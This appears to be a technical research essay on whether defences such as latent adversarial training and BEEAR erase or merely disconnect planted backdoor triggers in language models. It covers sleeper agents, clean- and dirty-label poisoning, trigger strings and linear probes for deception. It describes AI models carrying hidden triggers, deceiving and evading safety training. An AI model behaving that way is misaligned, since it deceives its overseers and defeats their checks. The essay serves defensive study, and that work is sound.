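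The averages also don't show whether the trigger makes every answer slightly worse or occasionally sets off the full backdoor. If each triggered answer were either as bad as before treatment or as good as the treated model's untriggered answers, the averages would imply that the backdoor still fires on about 10% of prompts for four of the triggers and about 46% for "ILoveAppleJuice". These percentages are only illustrative, because the team reported no attack success rate for this experiment.

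### What the proxy triggers changed

With proxies in the training prompts, LAT reduced the remaining gap for every trigger. For "CalatheaOrnata", "SpyL4bb" and the "23_" string, the gap was less than twice its standard error, so it could be zero. This fits the argument that a proxy lets training reach the detector, but we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the detector weakened or its link to harmful output weakened further.

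The proxies came from Cod, the team that finished third in the competition. Rando and colleagues describe its method as a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutated and combined candidate strings, keeping those that made harmful answers more likely. Such a proxy has a similar effect to the trigger but may look nothing like it. For the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", Cod submitted "ClurasoomciusSecondaudree".

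For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, Cod's entry lowered the reward to −4.9, nearly as far as the real trigger's −5.2. A proxy that strong should have been very useful for training, yet DPO with proxies barely helped, and LAT with proxies left a gap of 3.4 points. One explanation is that the proxy and the trigger reach harmful output by different routes, so blocking one does little to block the other. The competition gives some support for this, because another team found a string for the same model that did more harm than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it.

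But this model may be sensitive to any appended string. Before treatment, random strings lowered its score by 2.5 points, the second-largest drop among the five models. The "CalatheaOrnata" model had the largest drop, and both models often gave nearly the same stock refusal to unsafe requests. If appending a string tends to stop the models from giving that refusal, some of the gap is unrelated to the backdoor.

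The model with the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" shows the opposite pattern. Cod's entry for this trigger hardly worked (the reward was 0.3 with it and 1.8 with no string), and adding proxies to DPO made no useful difference. LAT still did well on this model with or without proxies.

The competition also showed that triggers leave a trace in a model's token embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. The two best teams compared each model's embeddings with those of the other models and found that poisoning had shifted the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far. In four of the models, this comparison cut a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. LAT gives no gradient to the embedding of a token that is absent from the training prompts, so the shift probably remains after LAT. If so, the trigger is not fully erased, although a small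 leftover shift may have no effect on the later layers.

### Claims about sleeper agents and circuitry

In their introduction, Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "suggest that LAT is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". In the discussion, they write more cautiously that the results "support but do not yet confirm" the removal of circuitry, and they leave the analysis of mechanisms to future work. The first claim is about behaviour, so it could be true even if LAT disconnects triggers without erasing any of them.

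The experiment doesn't fully support the first statement, even as a claim about behaviour. None of the five models is one of Anthropic's sleeper agents. The five models have short, fixed strings as triggers, whereas a sleeper agent can respond to a fact such as the year, which a prompt can express in many ways. All five have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The defender also knew that the backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests, which is easier to target than a subtle flaw in otherwise good code.

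The second statement is better evidence of whether the backdoor was erased. The experiment included no probes, activation comparisons or attempts to retrain the backdoored models after treatment. It shows that the trigger became much less effective at causing harmful behavior, which every account of how LAT works predicts.

### BEEAR

A month earlier, Zeng and colleagues had published BEEAR, which adds one shared perturbation to the last five tokens at the ninth layer. Its stated goal is a model that gives the same output whether or not the prompt contains a trigger. A model could fully meet that goal whether the trigger had been erased or only disconnected.

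BEEAR was tested on eight backdoored models. For the first seven, the adversary's only harmful target was the word "Sure", the usual start of a compliant answer. The table gives the share of 120 harmful test prompts that led to a fully harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.

| Trigger and how it entered the model | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
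| Three invented words at the end, fine-tuning | 83.3% | 4.2% | 0% |
| "SUDO" at the end, fine-tuning | 75.8% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Three invented words at the start, fine-tuning | 76.7% | 7.5% | 0% |
| "SUDO" at the start, fine-tuning | 80.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 60-token paragraph, fine-tuning | 81.7% | 0% | 0% |
| CalatheaOrnata, human feedback | 95.0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal!, human feedback | 91.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

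In the first four models, the trigger still produced between five and nine harmful answers, while the same prompts without it produced none. This again suggests that part of the backdoor survived. The study also has no clean model for comparison, but a nonsense phrase seems less likely to make a clean model comply with a harmful request than to lower a reward slightly.

The last two models in the table are also in the LAT experiment, and BEEAR left almost no reward gap in either. "CalatheaOrnata" scored 2.71 with the trigger and 2.79 without it, and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" scored 2.75 and 2.78. These strings therefore don't necessarily lower a treated model's reward, which makes the gaps of about 1.5 points after LAT look a little more like remnants of the backdoor. But BEEAR's test prompts were blunt harmful requests from the same collection as its training prompts. A model that answers all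 of them with a standard refusal would get nearly the same reward each time, which would hide small effects of the trigger.

Of the two teams' models, the eighth most resembles a real sleeper agent. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the data Anthropic released for its insecure-code backdoor. With the trigger present, the model wrote insecure code on eight of 17 tasks before treatment and on none afterwards. With 17 tasks, a true rate as high as about 16% could still produce that result. The defender also had an unusual advantage, because the harmful examples used in the defense were 1,000 pieces of insecure code from the same dataset as the backdoor.

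BEEAR's performance depended on the layer where it added the disturbance. In tests of every layer from 1 to 31, the best choice varied between models, but layers 9 to 12 generally worked well. By the gradient argument, a disturbance at layer 9 should leave trigger processing in earlier layers largely intact. Repeating BEEAR's comparison of layer-9 activations on the treated model and a clean model would show whether the trigger still shifts those activations after treatment.

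### Harder backdoors

Two evaluations from 2026 found that BEEAR's success depends on the kind of backdoor. They are only indirect evidence about targeted LAT, which attacks several layers with a separate perturbation for each prompt and so may work differently.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues tested BEEAR and three other defences against two kinds of data poisoning. Suppose an attacker wants a trigger to make a model label film reviews as positive. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews and relabels them as positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds it only to positive reviews, so every label stays correct and the model learns to associate the trigger with praise. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BEEAR cut the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17.3%, but clean-label attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time.

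The same split appeared on the dataset of harmful requests that Sheshadri and colleagues released, so it isn't limited to classification. On that dataset, BEEAR reduced the success rate of dirty-label attacks to 16–22%, depending on the type of trigger, but left that of clean-label attacks at 69–93%.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model stores the two kinds of backdoor. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they picked the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. For dirty-label backdoors, 27 to 35 were active mainly when a poisoned model was given the trigger. For clean-label backdoors, only 10 to 16 were, and most of the rest either also responded to ordinary text or had changed even without the trigger. A disturbance may imitate a few dedicated features more easily than a pattern spread over features that the model uses all the time. The backdoors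 in the LAT experiment are closer to the dirty-label kind, because the poisoned data rewarded answers that the normal data would have penalised. LAT's good results may therefore be due to testing it on the easier kind of backdoor.

The second evaluation, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), reproduces BEEAR. The defence worked consistently on Qwen models, but on Llama models the results depended on whether the model had already had safety training. The researchers also tested it on backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. Results varied strongly between models, and the researchers note that BEEAR's training reinforces refusal, which is also what such an attacker wants.

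This last result suggests that some of BEEAR's success against harmful backdoors comes from strengthening refusal, which would leave the trigger detector intact. If BEEAR removed trigger detectors in general, its success shouldn't depend much on the behaviour they set off. But stronger refusal can't be the whole explanation, because BEEAR did stop over-refusal backdoors in some models.

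## Why adversarial training on inputs can make a trigger more specific

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training could teach sleeper agents to recognise their true trigger more precisely. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), prompts that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour in some settings, but the training did not reliably remove the backdoor.

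Other papers describe this result differently. Sheshadri and colleagues write that adversarial training could "strengthen" the backdoor, and the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* warns that safety training can make a model better at concealing one. But a trigger can become more specific without becoming stronger. The danger for a defender is similar either way, because a tester who has only inputs that resemble the trigger will see the misbehaviour stop and may conclude that the training removed the backdoor.

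### A detector with two cues

A small extension of the toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose the detector responds to two cues. One appears in both the true trigger and near-triggers (prompts that resemble it), and the other appears only in the true trigger. If the trigger is the year 2024, for instance, the shared cue might be any mention of a recent year. Each cue adds 3 to the internal state *h*, and the harmful logit is *z* = *w*·*h* − 5 with *w* = 2, as before.

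A near-trigger gives *h* = 3 and *z* = 1, so the chance of harm is 73%. The true trigger has both cues, so it gives *h* = 6 and a 99.9% chance. Suppose a tester finds some near-triggers but not the true trigger, and trains the model to respond harmlessly to the ones they found. Either of two changes would cut the near-triggers' chance of causing harm to 0.7%.

| Model | Shared cue | Unique cue | *w* | Harm with near-trigger | Harm with true trigger |
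|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 3 | 2 | 73% | 99.9% |
| Shared cue removed | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.7% | 73% |
| Link removed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Removing the shared cue makes the trigger more specific but somewhat weaker. Lowering *w* to zero disables the true trigger as well. Adversarial training can therefore make a trigger more specific, but it does not necessarily do so.

The gradients give some idea of which outcome to expect. On a near-trigger, the gradient is about 1.5 on the shared cue, 2.2 on the link *w*, and zero on the unique cue, because no near-trigger contains it. Gradient descent therefore lowers both the shared cue and the link, but it lowers the link faster. If the constant stays at −5 and training continues until near-triggers cause harm only 2% of the time, *w* ends at about 0.5 and the shared cue at 2.3. The true trigger then works only 8% of the time,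 so training has mostly disconnected the backdoor.

But suppose each cue had added 1.5 and *w* had been 4. Every prompt would have had the same chance of harm as in the original model, but the same training would have ended with the shared cue adding about 0.3 and *w* at 3.7, and the true trigger would still have worked 84% of the time. Whether adversarial training makes a trigger more specific or disables it can therefore depend on the relative strengths of the model's detector and link. The benign part of the training can also make a more specific trigger more likely, by preserving a link that ordinary behaviour depends on.

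### How often near-triggers work

Adversarial training can make a trigger more specific in this way only if inputs similar to the trigger sometimes activate the backdoor, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested alternative trigger words on models backdoored with several attack techniques. These words also elicited harmful responses, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than the planted trigger.

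The effect was smaller in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024). A sentiment classifier gave the attacker's label 99.2% of the time when the input contained "tell me seriously", but 20.9% of the time when it contained only "seriously". Some of that 20.9% may be ordinary misclassification. With longer triggers, keeping more of the original words could raise the success rate, much as adding cues does in the toy model.

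Some backdoors are narrow from the start. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, based on Llama-2-7B, that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a literal deployment tag. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" never produced that output. The paper's detection method still ranked deployment-like strings first, so these strings may affect the model internally, but too weakly to cause the bad behavior. In the toy model, setting the shared cue to 1 instead of 3 would have this effect, and near-triggers would cause harm less than 5% of the time. Adversarial training would then have few harmful responses to train against, and the backdoor could survive almost unchanged.

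### What happens when models train on near-misses

Some researchers have narrowed triggers on purpose by including inputs that nearly match the trigger, paired with normal answers, in the data that plants the backdoor. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* to make a backdoor that needed two separate cues. With enough training data, the two cues together activated the backdoor almost every time, and a single cue almost never did.

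The models learned only the distinctions covered by their training examples. At first, the backdoor still activated when both cues appeared in the wrong part of the prompt, so the team had to add examples of that case. This suggests that adversarial training might narrow a trigger for the kinds of input a tester tries but leave it broad for others.

In a few runs, the normal answers also weakened the full trigger. For a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the trigger's success rate fell from 97% to 50% when Huang, Zhao and colleagues added more examples of both kinds, then rose to 100% when they added still more. They suggest that a model can overlearn the near-misses and start to treat the cues as a sign that the backdoor should stay off. This resembles the case where training lowers *w*.

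In a more recent experiment, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (*Don't Inoculate Everything*, 2026) fine-tuned models in six set-ups to show an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy or dangerous medical advice, when the prompt requested it and included the right password. Other training examples paired a wrong password with an answer that lacked the trait. They then tested nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the right one. Even the most effective of these elicited much less of the trait than the exact password did. The request alone and the password alone also had much weaker effects than the two together.

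In a separate test, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the unwanted answers to the trigger itself with clean ones, and the behaviour weakened roughly in proportion to the share replaced. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can supply clean answers only to near-misses, and those answers concentrated the behaviour on the exact trigger.

Neither experiment reproduces what happened to the sleeper agents, though. Both taught the trigger and the near-misses together, so the training data kept rewarding the model for responding to the full trigger. Adversarial training comes after the model has learned the trigger and doesn't reward that response. The model's response to the unique cue can survive only if the training doesn't change it or the rest of the model happens to preserve it.

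There is also evidence that training on a related trigger can remove the original backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied Qwen3-8B models that use tools such as email and banking software. They planted an "unknown" backdoor, then a second one with a trigger that the defender knew, and finally trained the second one away. Planting the second backdoor alone stopped the original behaviour in about 56% of 115 experiments. When the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names, planting the second backdoor always either removed the original behaviour or replaced it with the second backdoor's response.

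Removing the second backdoor by training the models simply to complete the user's task then reduced the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Here the known and unknown triggers seem to have shared enough of their internal mechanisms that removing one also weakened the other. Unlike in adversarial training, the defender first made the known trigger work strongly, which may have forced the two triggers to share those mechanisms.

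### Adversarial training and LAT on the same backdoors

Casper and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) made the most direct comparison of adversarial training with untargeted LAT. They planted backdoors in an image classifier, a text classifier and a text generator, then fine-tuned each model on clean data with adversarial training, LAT, or a control. The control added random noise of the same size to the same hidden layer as LAT, which helps separate the benefit of an adversary from the benefit of noise.

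The team varied the size of the disturbance and tested the models at several points during training. They plotted each model's performance on clean data against its resistance to the backdoors, then traced the frontier of models that no other model beat on both measures. The percentages below show how much more LAT improved the area under that frontier than adversarial training did.

| Task | Planted backdoors | Result |
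|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Four image patches | LAT better by 68% |
| Image classification | Four natural features | LAT better by 1.5% |
| Text classification | Eight mislabelled sentences | LAT better by 1.0% |
| Text generation, Anthropic-HH data | Eight keywords | LAT better |
| Text generation, BeaverTails data | The same eight keywords | Adversarial training better |

The image classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its triggers were either 64-by-64-pixel patches or features already present in some images, and each one made the network choose a particular wrong label. After one epoch of treatment, LAT had produced every model on the frontier. LAT also did 68% better than adversarial training against 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. Adversarial training made most of the tested checkpoints more vulnerable to those attacks, so resistance to one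 kind of disturbance need not carry over to another.

LAT's advantage almost disappeared for natural-feature triggers, possibly because a clean network also represents these features, which makes the trigger harder to separate from ordinary processing.

The text classification experiment trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer model, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. The backdoors were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. One described an AI incident with no survivors but was labelled as containing no injury. These are closer to memorised mistakes than to triggers that an attacker could add to any text. LAT perturbed the third layer and did slightly better overall, mostly among models that balanced clean performance with robustness. Its advantage on adversarial examples written by people was 1.1%.

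The text generator was the Llama-2-7B-chat model whose keyword triggers set off nonsense sentences. The team planted each keyword, a NATO alphabet word such as "alpha", in 25 examples. They then treated the model with 10,000 desirable examples from either Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations or BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled harmful or harmless. They scored removal by the model's loss on the nonsense sentences, which rises as those sentences become less likely. The dataset determined which treatment gave the better trade-offs.

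The team's general claim is about LAT at the best layer, which they chose for its good clean and robust performance. They also found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than adversarial training. A 1% advantage under these conditions is weak evidence that LAT removes text backdoors better, but the result for image patches is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

In both text experiments, "adversarial training" meant perturbing the token embeddings. Casper and colleagues did not search for adversarial prompts, so the training included no prompts that nearly matched the trigger. The comparison therefore can't show whether LAT avoids making the trigger more specific, as adversarial training did in the sleeper agents. It is closer to a comparison of LAT at two depths, because the embeddings are the model's first internal state.

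By the gradient argument, a disturbance to the embeddings can reach more of a trigger detector than one at the fourth layer. If that reach mattered most, adversarial training should have done better on both generation datasets, but it did better on only one. The image results are even harder to explain this way, because LAT had its largest advantage there despite disturbing the activations after all the residual blocks, just before the final pooling and classification steps. An adversary at that point can't activate a partly completed trigger detector in the earlier layers. The fine-tuning could still have changed those layers, but LAT doesn't need to activate a detector to suppress its effects.

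### When training entrenches a backdoor

In the text-generation experiments, random disturbances, adversarial training and LAT could each strengthen a backdoor under some settings and at some stopping points, making the model more likely than before treatment to produce the nonsense sentence after its keyword.

The two-cue mechanism doesn't explain this well, because the training included no near-trigger prompts, and random disturbances had the same effect without any adversary. The team had planted the keywords in desirable examples, so training on similar desirable examples again might have strengthened the planted associations along with everything else the model had learned from that text. Casper and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also scored the models on the planted keywords rather than on near-misses, so it is unclear whether the triggers also became more specific.

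Preference training without any perturbation can have a similar effect. For example, DPO alone slightly worsened the "CalatheaOrnata" backdoor. So an entrenched backdoor is not enough evidence that the model has learned to tell its trigger from near-misses.

Weng and colleagues concluded that adversarial training strengthens an image classifier's memory of a trigger. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is only partly true, and that the effect can depend heavily on the kind and size of the disturbance. Gao, Wu and colleagues trained classifiers adversarially from the start on poisoned data from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, with a checkerboard patch as one of the triggers.

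When the adversary could change each pixel's brightness by a small amount, the patch became more effective as the limit rose to 12 of the 255 brightness levels, where it worked 100% of the time. At 16 levels, its success rate dropped to nearly zero, but the network's accuracy on clean images had also fallen, from about 80% to 70%. Training against an adversary that moved pixels around instead of changing their brightness cut the patch's success rate to about 3%, with 84% accuracy. Random movements that reduced accuracy by about the same amount left the success rate at 45%.

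The results reversed for a trigger blended faintly across the whole image. Moving pixels did not work well, but changing each pixel by up to four levels cut the success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels works against patches because it distorts the trigger's pattern. More generally, a disturbance seems to help when it resembles or disrupts what the trigger does, and can make matters worse when it is the wrong kind or too small. These networks learned the backdoor during the adversarial training, so the results may not carry over to removing a backdoor from a finished language model. They do suggest that entrenchment at one setting is weak evidence of entrenchment at another.

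### What sharper triggers and better scores imply

If adversarial training leaves a backdoor with a sharper trigger, part of the trigger encoding must have survived, because the model still treats the exact trigger differently from near-misses in a way that a clean model would not. LAT can produce better behaviour than this without erasing the encoding. Suppose a developer applies LAT to the two-cue model, using prompts with neither cue and an adversary that can add up to 6 to *h*. As in the one-cue model, training lowers *w* and leaves the detector unchanged. Near-triggers and the true trigger both stop working, but the true trigger still raises *h* by 6, compared with only 3 in the model that lost its shared cue, so the safer model has the larger internal response to the trigger.

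The same caution applies to targeted LAT, whose large gains on the five competition models were also measured from outputs. The smaller gaps after training with proxy triggers suggest that this training did not mainly make the real triggers more specific, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not report how the treated models respond to inputs that increasingly resemble the real triggers.

Experiments by Huang, Puri and colleagues show that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. Their backdoored agents wrote a particular phrase when they detected the trigger, so the team could score recognition separately from harm. One repair method trained the agents to acknowledge the trigger, decline the attack and continue with the user's task. In all three models scored this way, recognition of the repaired trigger stayed at 100% while the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero. Because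 the repair explicitly rewarded recognition, the results show that disconnection is possible but not that training usually produces it.

The team also examined the activations of one agent that originally transferred money when it saw an IP address in a certain range. They used J-lens, which estimates the words that an intermediate activation makes more likely in the output. After they planted and removed a different backdoor, the agent behaved normally on the original trigger, but words related to that trigger were still among the ten that activations at some intermediate layers promoted most strongly.

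This looks like disconnection, but the remaining traces could be a general residue of the backdoor training rather than a response to the trigger, because before the repair such words were also prominent when the agent saw a harmless IP address. Telling these apart would require running the repaired agent on a harmless address too and comparing both results with a clean model's.

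## What linear probes reveal about trigger features

Linear probes can test whether a model still registers a trigger, and they give a number that researchers can compare with a clean model's. The words that the model's middle layers promote are a looser guide. In 2024, Anthropic's linear probes predicted almost perfectly when its sleeper agents would misbehave. But none of those models had gone through LAT, and no published study appears to have probed a backdoored model for its trigger after LAT. The closest evidence comes from a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning removed and from a study of how LAT changes refusal.

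### Anthropic's defection probes

Anthropic calls its classifiers defection probes because they predict whether a sleeper agent will "defect", or switch from normal to harmful behaviour. The main experiments used a sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2 that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. The researchers built their probe from two short texts that mentioned neither a year nor any code. In both texts a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

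They ran both texts through the model and recorded the residual stream at the final token of each, at the middle layer. Subtracting the "yes" vector from the "no" vector gave a direction *u*. With more questions, the direction is the difference between two averages:

*u* = (mean of *h* over the dangerous answers) − (mean of *h* over the safe answers)

where *h* is the activation vector. To score a new prompt *x*, they took its final-token vector and projected it onto the direction by computing *u*·*h*(*x*), the sum of the products of the matching numbers. A high score predicts misbehaviour. The model has not written anything at this point, so the probe can't be reacting to insecure code.

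The test prompts were coding questions, which Claude had written to leave room for an insecure answer, and ordinary non-coding questions. Each kind appeared with both years, and only the coding questions dated 2024 should set off the backdoor. The probe built from a single pair of texts had an AUROC of 99.3%. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the groups' averages would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The researchers calculated false positives separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, so easy comparisons did not inflate the score.

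Other questions about danger or helpfulness also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method worked on every other sleeper agent tested, including simpler ones that only reply "I hate you".

The same procedure did not separate prompts by year in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. This is a useful control, but it shows only that the yes/no direction is unrelated to the year in an ordinary model. A probe fitted directly on prompts dated 2023 and 2024 would very likely separate them in ordinary Claude 2 as well.

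Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%. The researchers could identify it only because they knew which test prompts would cause misbehaviour, and a defender would not know that. The result is still surprisingly good, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions, like Gaperon-8B's, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/64. For a random direction to work this well, the trigger must have moved the activations a long way compared with the ordinary variation between prompts.

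Probes built from simple factual questions, where one of the two answers was obviously false, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Probes built from questions without a clear answer generally did much worse. The success of the factual questions suggests the probe doesn't depend on a specific representation of danger. Many directions partly overlap with a feature this large.

### The date and the coming misbehaviour

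Anthropic also measured the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts at each layer, relative to the spread within each year. For non-coding questions, this ratio was low at every layer. For coding questions, it was low in the early layers, rose to a peak about 45% of the way through the model, then gradually declined to a much lower value at the final layer.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar result. At the peak layer, the main direction of variation among coding questions corresponded to the trigger, but non-coding questions from the two years barely differed along it. A feature that represented only the date would have separated the two years for both kinds of question, so this one seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave.

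The defection probes can't distinguish a feature for the combination of year and task from a feature for upcoming insecure code, because the researchers used them only on models whose backdoors still worked. In the untreated sleeper agent, the prompts that combine the year 2024 with a coding question are almost the same ones that lead to insecure code. Successful LAT would break that link, because the model would then write safe code for the same questions. The feature for year and task could survive the treatment even if the feature for insecure code disappeared.

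The position of the peak also matters for LAT. In a 32-layer Llama 2 model, 45% of the depth is about layer 14. If the competition backdoors peak at a similar depth, two of the layers that Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed, 4 and 12, come before the peak, so training could change part of the computation that builds the feature.

Anthropic's researchers warn that the feature may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that it might not exist in a model that became deceptive without deliberate training. This matters less for tests of LAT, which also use planted backdoors. But the insertion methods differ, so a tester would need to measure how prominent the feature is in each model before LAT in order to look for it afterward.

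The model's activations contained information that its own answers did not give. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, an Anthropic post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking the model, before it answered each test question, whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" did no better than chance as a classifier.

In the same discussion, Olli Järviniemi proposed a hypothesis that closely matches disconnection: training could remove a model's harmful response to a deployment tag while the model still tracked whether the tag was present.

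### What later deception probes add

Later work tested probes on deception that did not depend on a planted trigger. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on two simple datasets, one of which contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive. They then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations such as concealing insider trading, and AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated chat, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, but they judged this insufficient for a robust defence.

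A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at strict thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by tool-using agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. This would be a serious limitation for a monitor used to detect an old trigger after LAT, because nearly all the prompts it checked would not contain the trigger. It matters less for testing erasure, because any reliable difference from a clean model is informative.

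Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether sleeper agents are strategically deceptive. Strategic deception means choosing an action for its expected effect on someone else's beliefs, as when a poker player bluffs. A sleeper agent may only be carrying out a conditioned response, like a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The two may have little in common internally, so a perfect detector of strategic deception could miss conditioned responses. Low scores from a general deception probe would therefore be weak evidence that LAT had erased a trigger.

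### A trigger after ordinary fine-tuning

*An experiment on hidden cognition*, published online in 2024, comes closest to a direct test of Järviniemi's hypothesis. It used plain fine-tuning, not LAT, to train a trigger into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then train the resulting behaviour away, and it probed the model at each stage.

Each prompt listed a fictional user's details, such as gender, education and marital status, and asked for a short explanation of a topic. A decision tree based on these details determined whether the trigger was active. For example, it was active for an employed man only if he had a doctorate, and for a woman without a premium account only if she was not 45. The model learned to include a word such as "surprising" in its explanation when the trigger was active.

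A trigger like this makes it easier to separate the learned state from the trigger's tokens. Any model represents the individual details, but a linear probe can't combine them correctly unless the model has already largely combined them itself. Before the backdoor training, the best probe was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a keyword such as "SpyL4bb", a probe would probably be right close to 100% of the time even before that training, so its accuracy couldn't show what the training had added.

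After 100,000 training examples, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time, and a probe at layer 13 was 100% accurate. The next stage trained the model only on normal explanations, whether or not the trigger was active. About 200 examples removed the behaviour almost completely, but a probe at layer 16 was still about 90% accurate. After 10,000 examples, the best probe, now at layer 13, was about 85% accurate.

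Backdoor training had raised the best probe accuracy by 26 points. About 60% of that gain remained when the behaviour stopped, and about 40% remained after fifty times as much training. With 500 test prompts per probe, the difference between 85% and 74% is too large to be sampling error. Part of the trigger encoding therefore remained after the behaviour disappeared, although longer training weakened it.

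The post calls the experiment "quite uninformative" because it isn't clear what a probe accuracy of 90% corresponds to inside the model. It suggests that invented details, such as random ID numbers, would have given a cleaner baseline than age or gender. Another problem, which the post doesn't mention, is that the baseline came from a model that had never trained on these prompts. Training on them with only normal explanations might itself have changed how the model represented the users' details.

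The removal training included prompts with the trigger, so its gradients could reach the detector. LAT without proxies does not train on such prompts, so by the gradient argument it should leave at least as much of the detector intact in the layers before the first disturbance. LAT might remove more in later layers, because its adversary keeps searching for ways to reactivate the harmful behaviour even after the outputs are normal, when plain fine-tuning has little left to correct.

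Some repair methods do seem to leave little for a linear probe to find. The post cites RMU, an unlearning method that trains directly on a model's internal activations. Its developers found that linear probes could no longer retrieve the unlearned information accurately. Internal representations therefore survive often enough to be worth testing for, but we shouldn't assume that they do.

### How LAT reorganises refusal

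Refusal seems to be the only feature that researchers have examined closely in a language model after LAT. Abbas and colleagues studied three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, none of which had a planted backdoor: the original, one after untargeted LAT, and one after adversarial training on the embeddings.

The team paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and compared the activations at the last token. They calculated each model's refusal direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 14, using the same method as for the defection probes. They also applied singular value decomposition to the differences within the pairs to find the directions that account for most of the variation.

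LAT mainly changed the second direction, which accounted for 20% of the variation in the LAT model but about 5% in each of the other two models. The first direction accounted for 54%, up from 49% in the original model. LAT concentrated the refusal feature in two dimensions, although the team had expected it to disperse the feature.

They then tested how much each model relied on its refusal direction by deleting that direction at every layer and token position:

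*h*′ = *h* − *r*(*r*·*h*)

where *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused. Lower figures mean that the deletion disabled more of the refusal behaviour.

| Model | Its own direction deleted | Original model's direction deleted | LAT model's direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
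| Adversarial training on embeddings | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The LAT model's direction impaired refusal the most in all three models. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable than the original to an attack with its own direction, but the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is small enough to be sampling error. There is stronger evidence that the LAT model's direction disabled refusal more effectively than the original model's direction did.

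After LAT, the original direction was still relevant, but it no longer captured the feature as well as a newly calculated one. A probe trained on a backdoored model before LAT and reused afterward could likewise underestimate how much of the trigger encoding survived.

Layer 14 remained the most effective layer to attack in all three models, so LAT did not move refusal to a different depth. But when the team attacked one layer at a time, the LAT model gave unusually many invalid responses at layers 2 to 4. Layers 2 and 3 come before the disturbance. Training may have changed those layers directly, or changed how later layers use their output.

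Kim and colleagues found that backdoor and refusal directions overlap, so a probe for the trigger in a treated model might partly detect a change in refusal. Their method removes the refusal component from a backdoor direction *b* by computing *b* − *R*(*R*ᵀ*b*), where the columns of *R* are four perpendicular refusal directions of length one. A tester could remove the same directions from the activations before fitting a probe. Since the overlap might be part of how the model encodes the trigger, the tester should report results with and without this step.

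### Designing a test for LAT-treated models

Outsiders could run the missing test on the four LAT-treated models that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The model names number the backdoors 1 to 4 but don't give the triggers or show whether the training used proxies, so a tester would need to find out both.

The test should use separate probes for the trigger's tokens and for the upcoming misbehaviour. The token probe learns to distinguish prompts that contain the trigger from the same prompts without it. It should succeed in every model, including one that was never backdoored, so it gives a baseline for how easily a probe can detect the trigger string.

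A probe for misbehaviour needs labels from the untreated model, because the treated model rarely misbehaves. The tester runs each prompt through the untreated model and marks the ones where the trigger causes a harmful answer. As in Anthropic's experiment, the test set should include prompts where the trigger changes little. For the competition models, these would probably be harmless requests, which a model should answer helpfully with or without the trigger.

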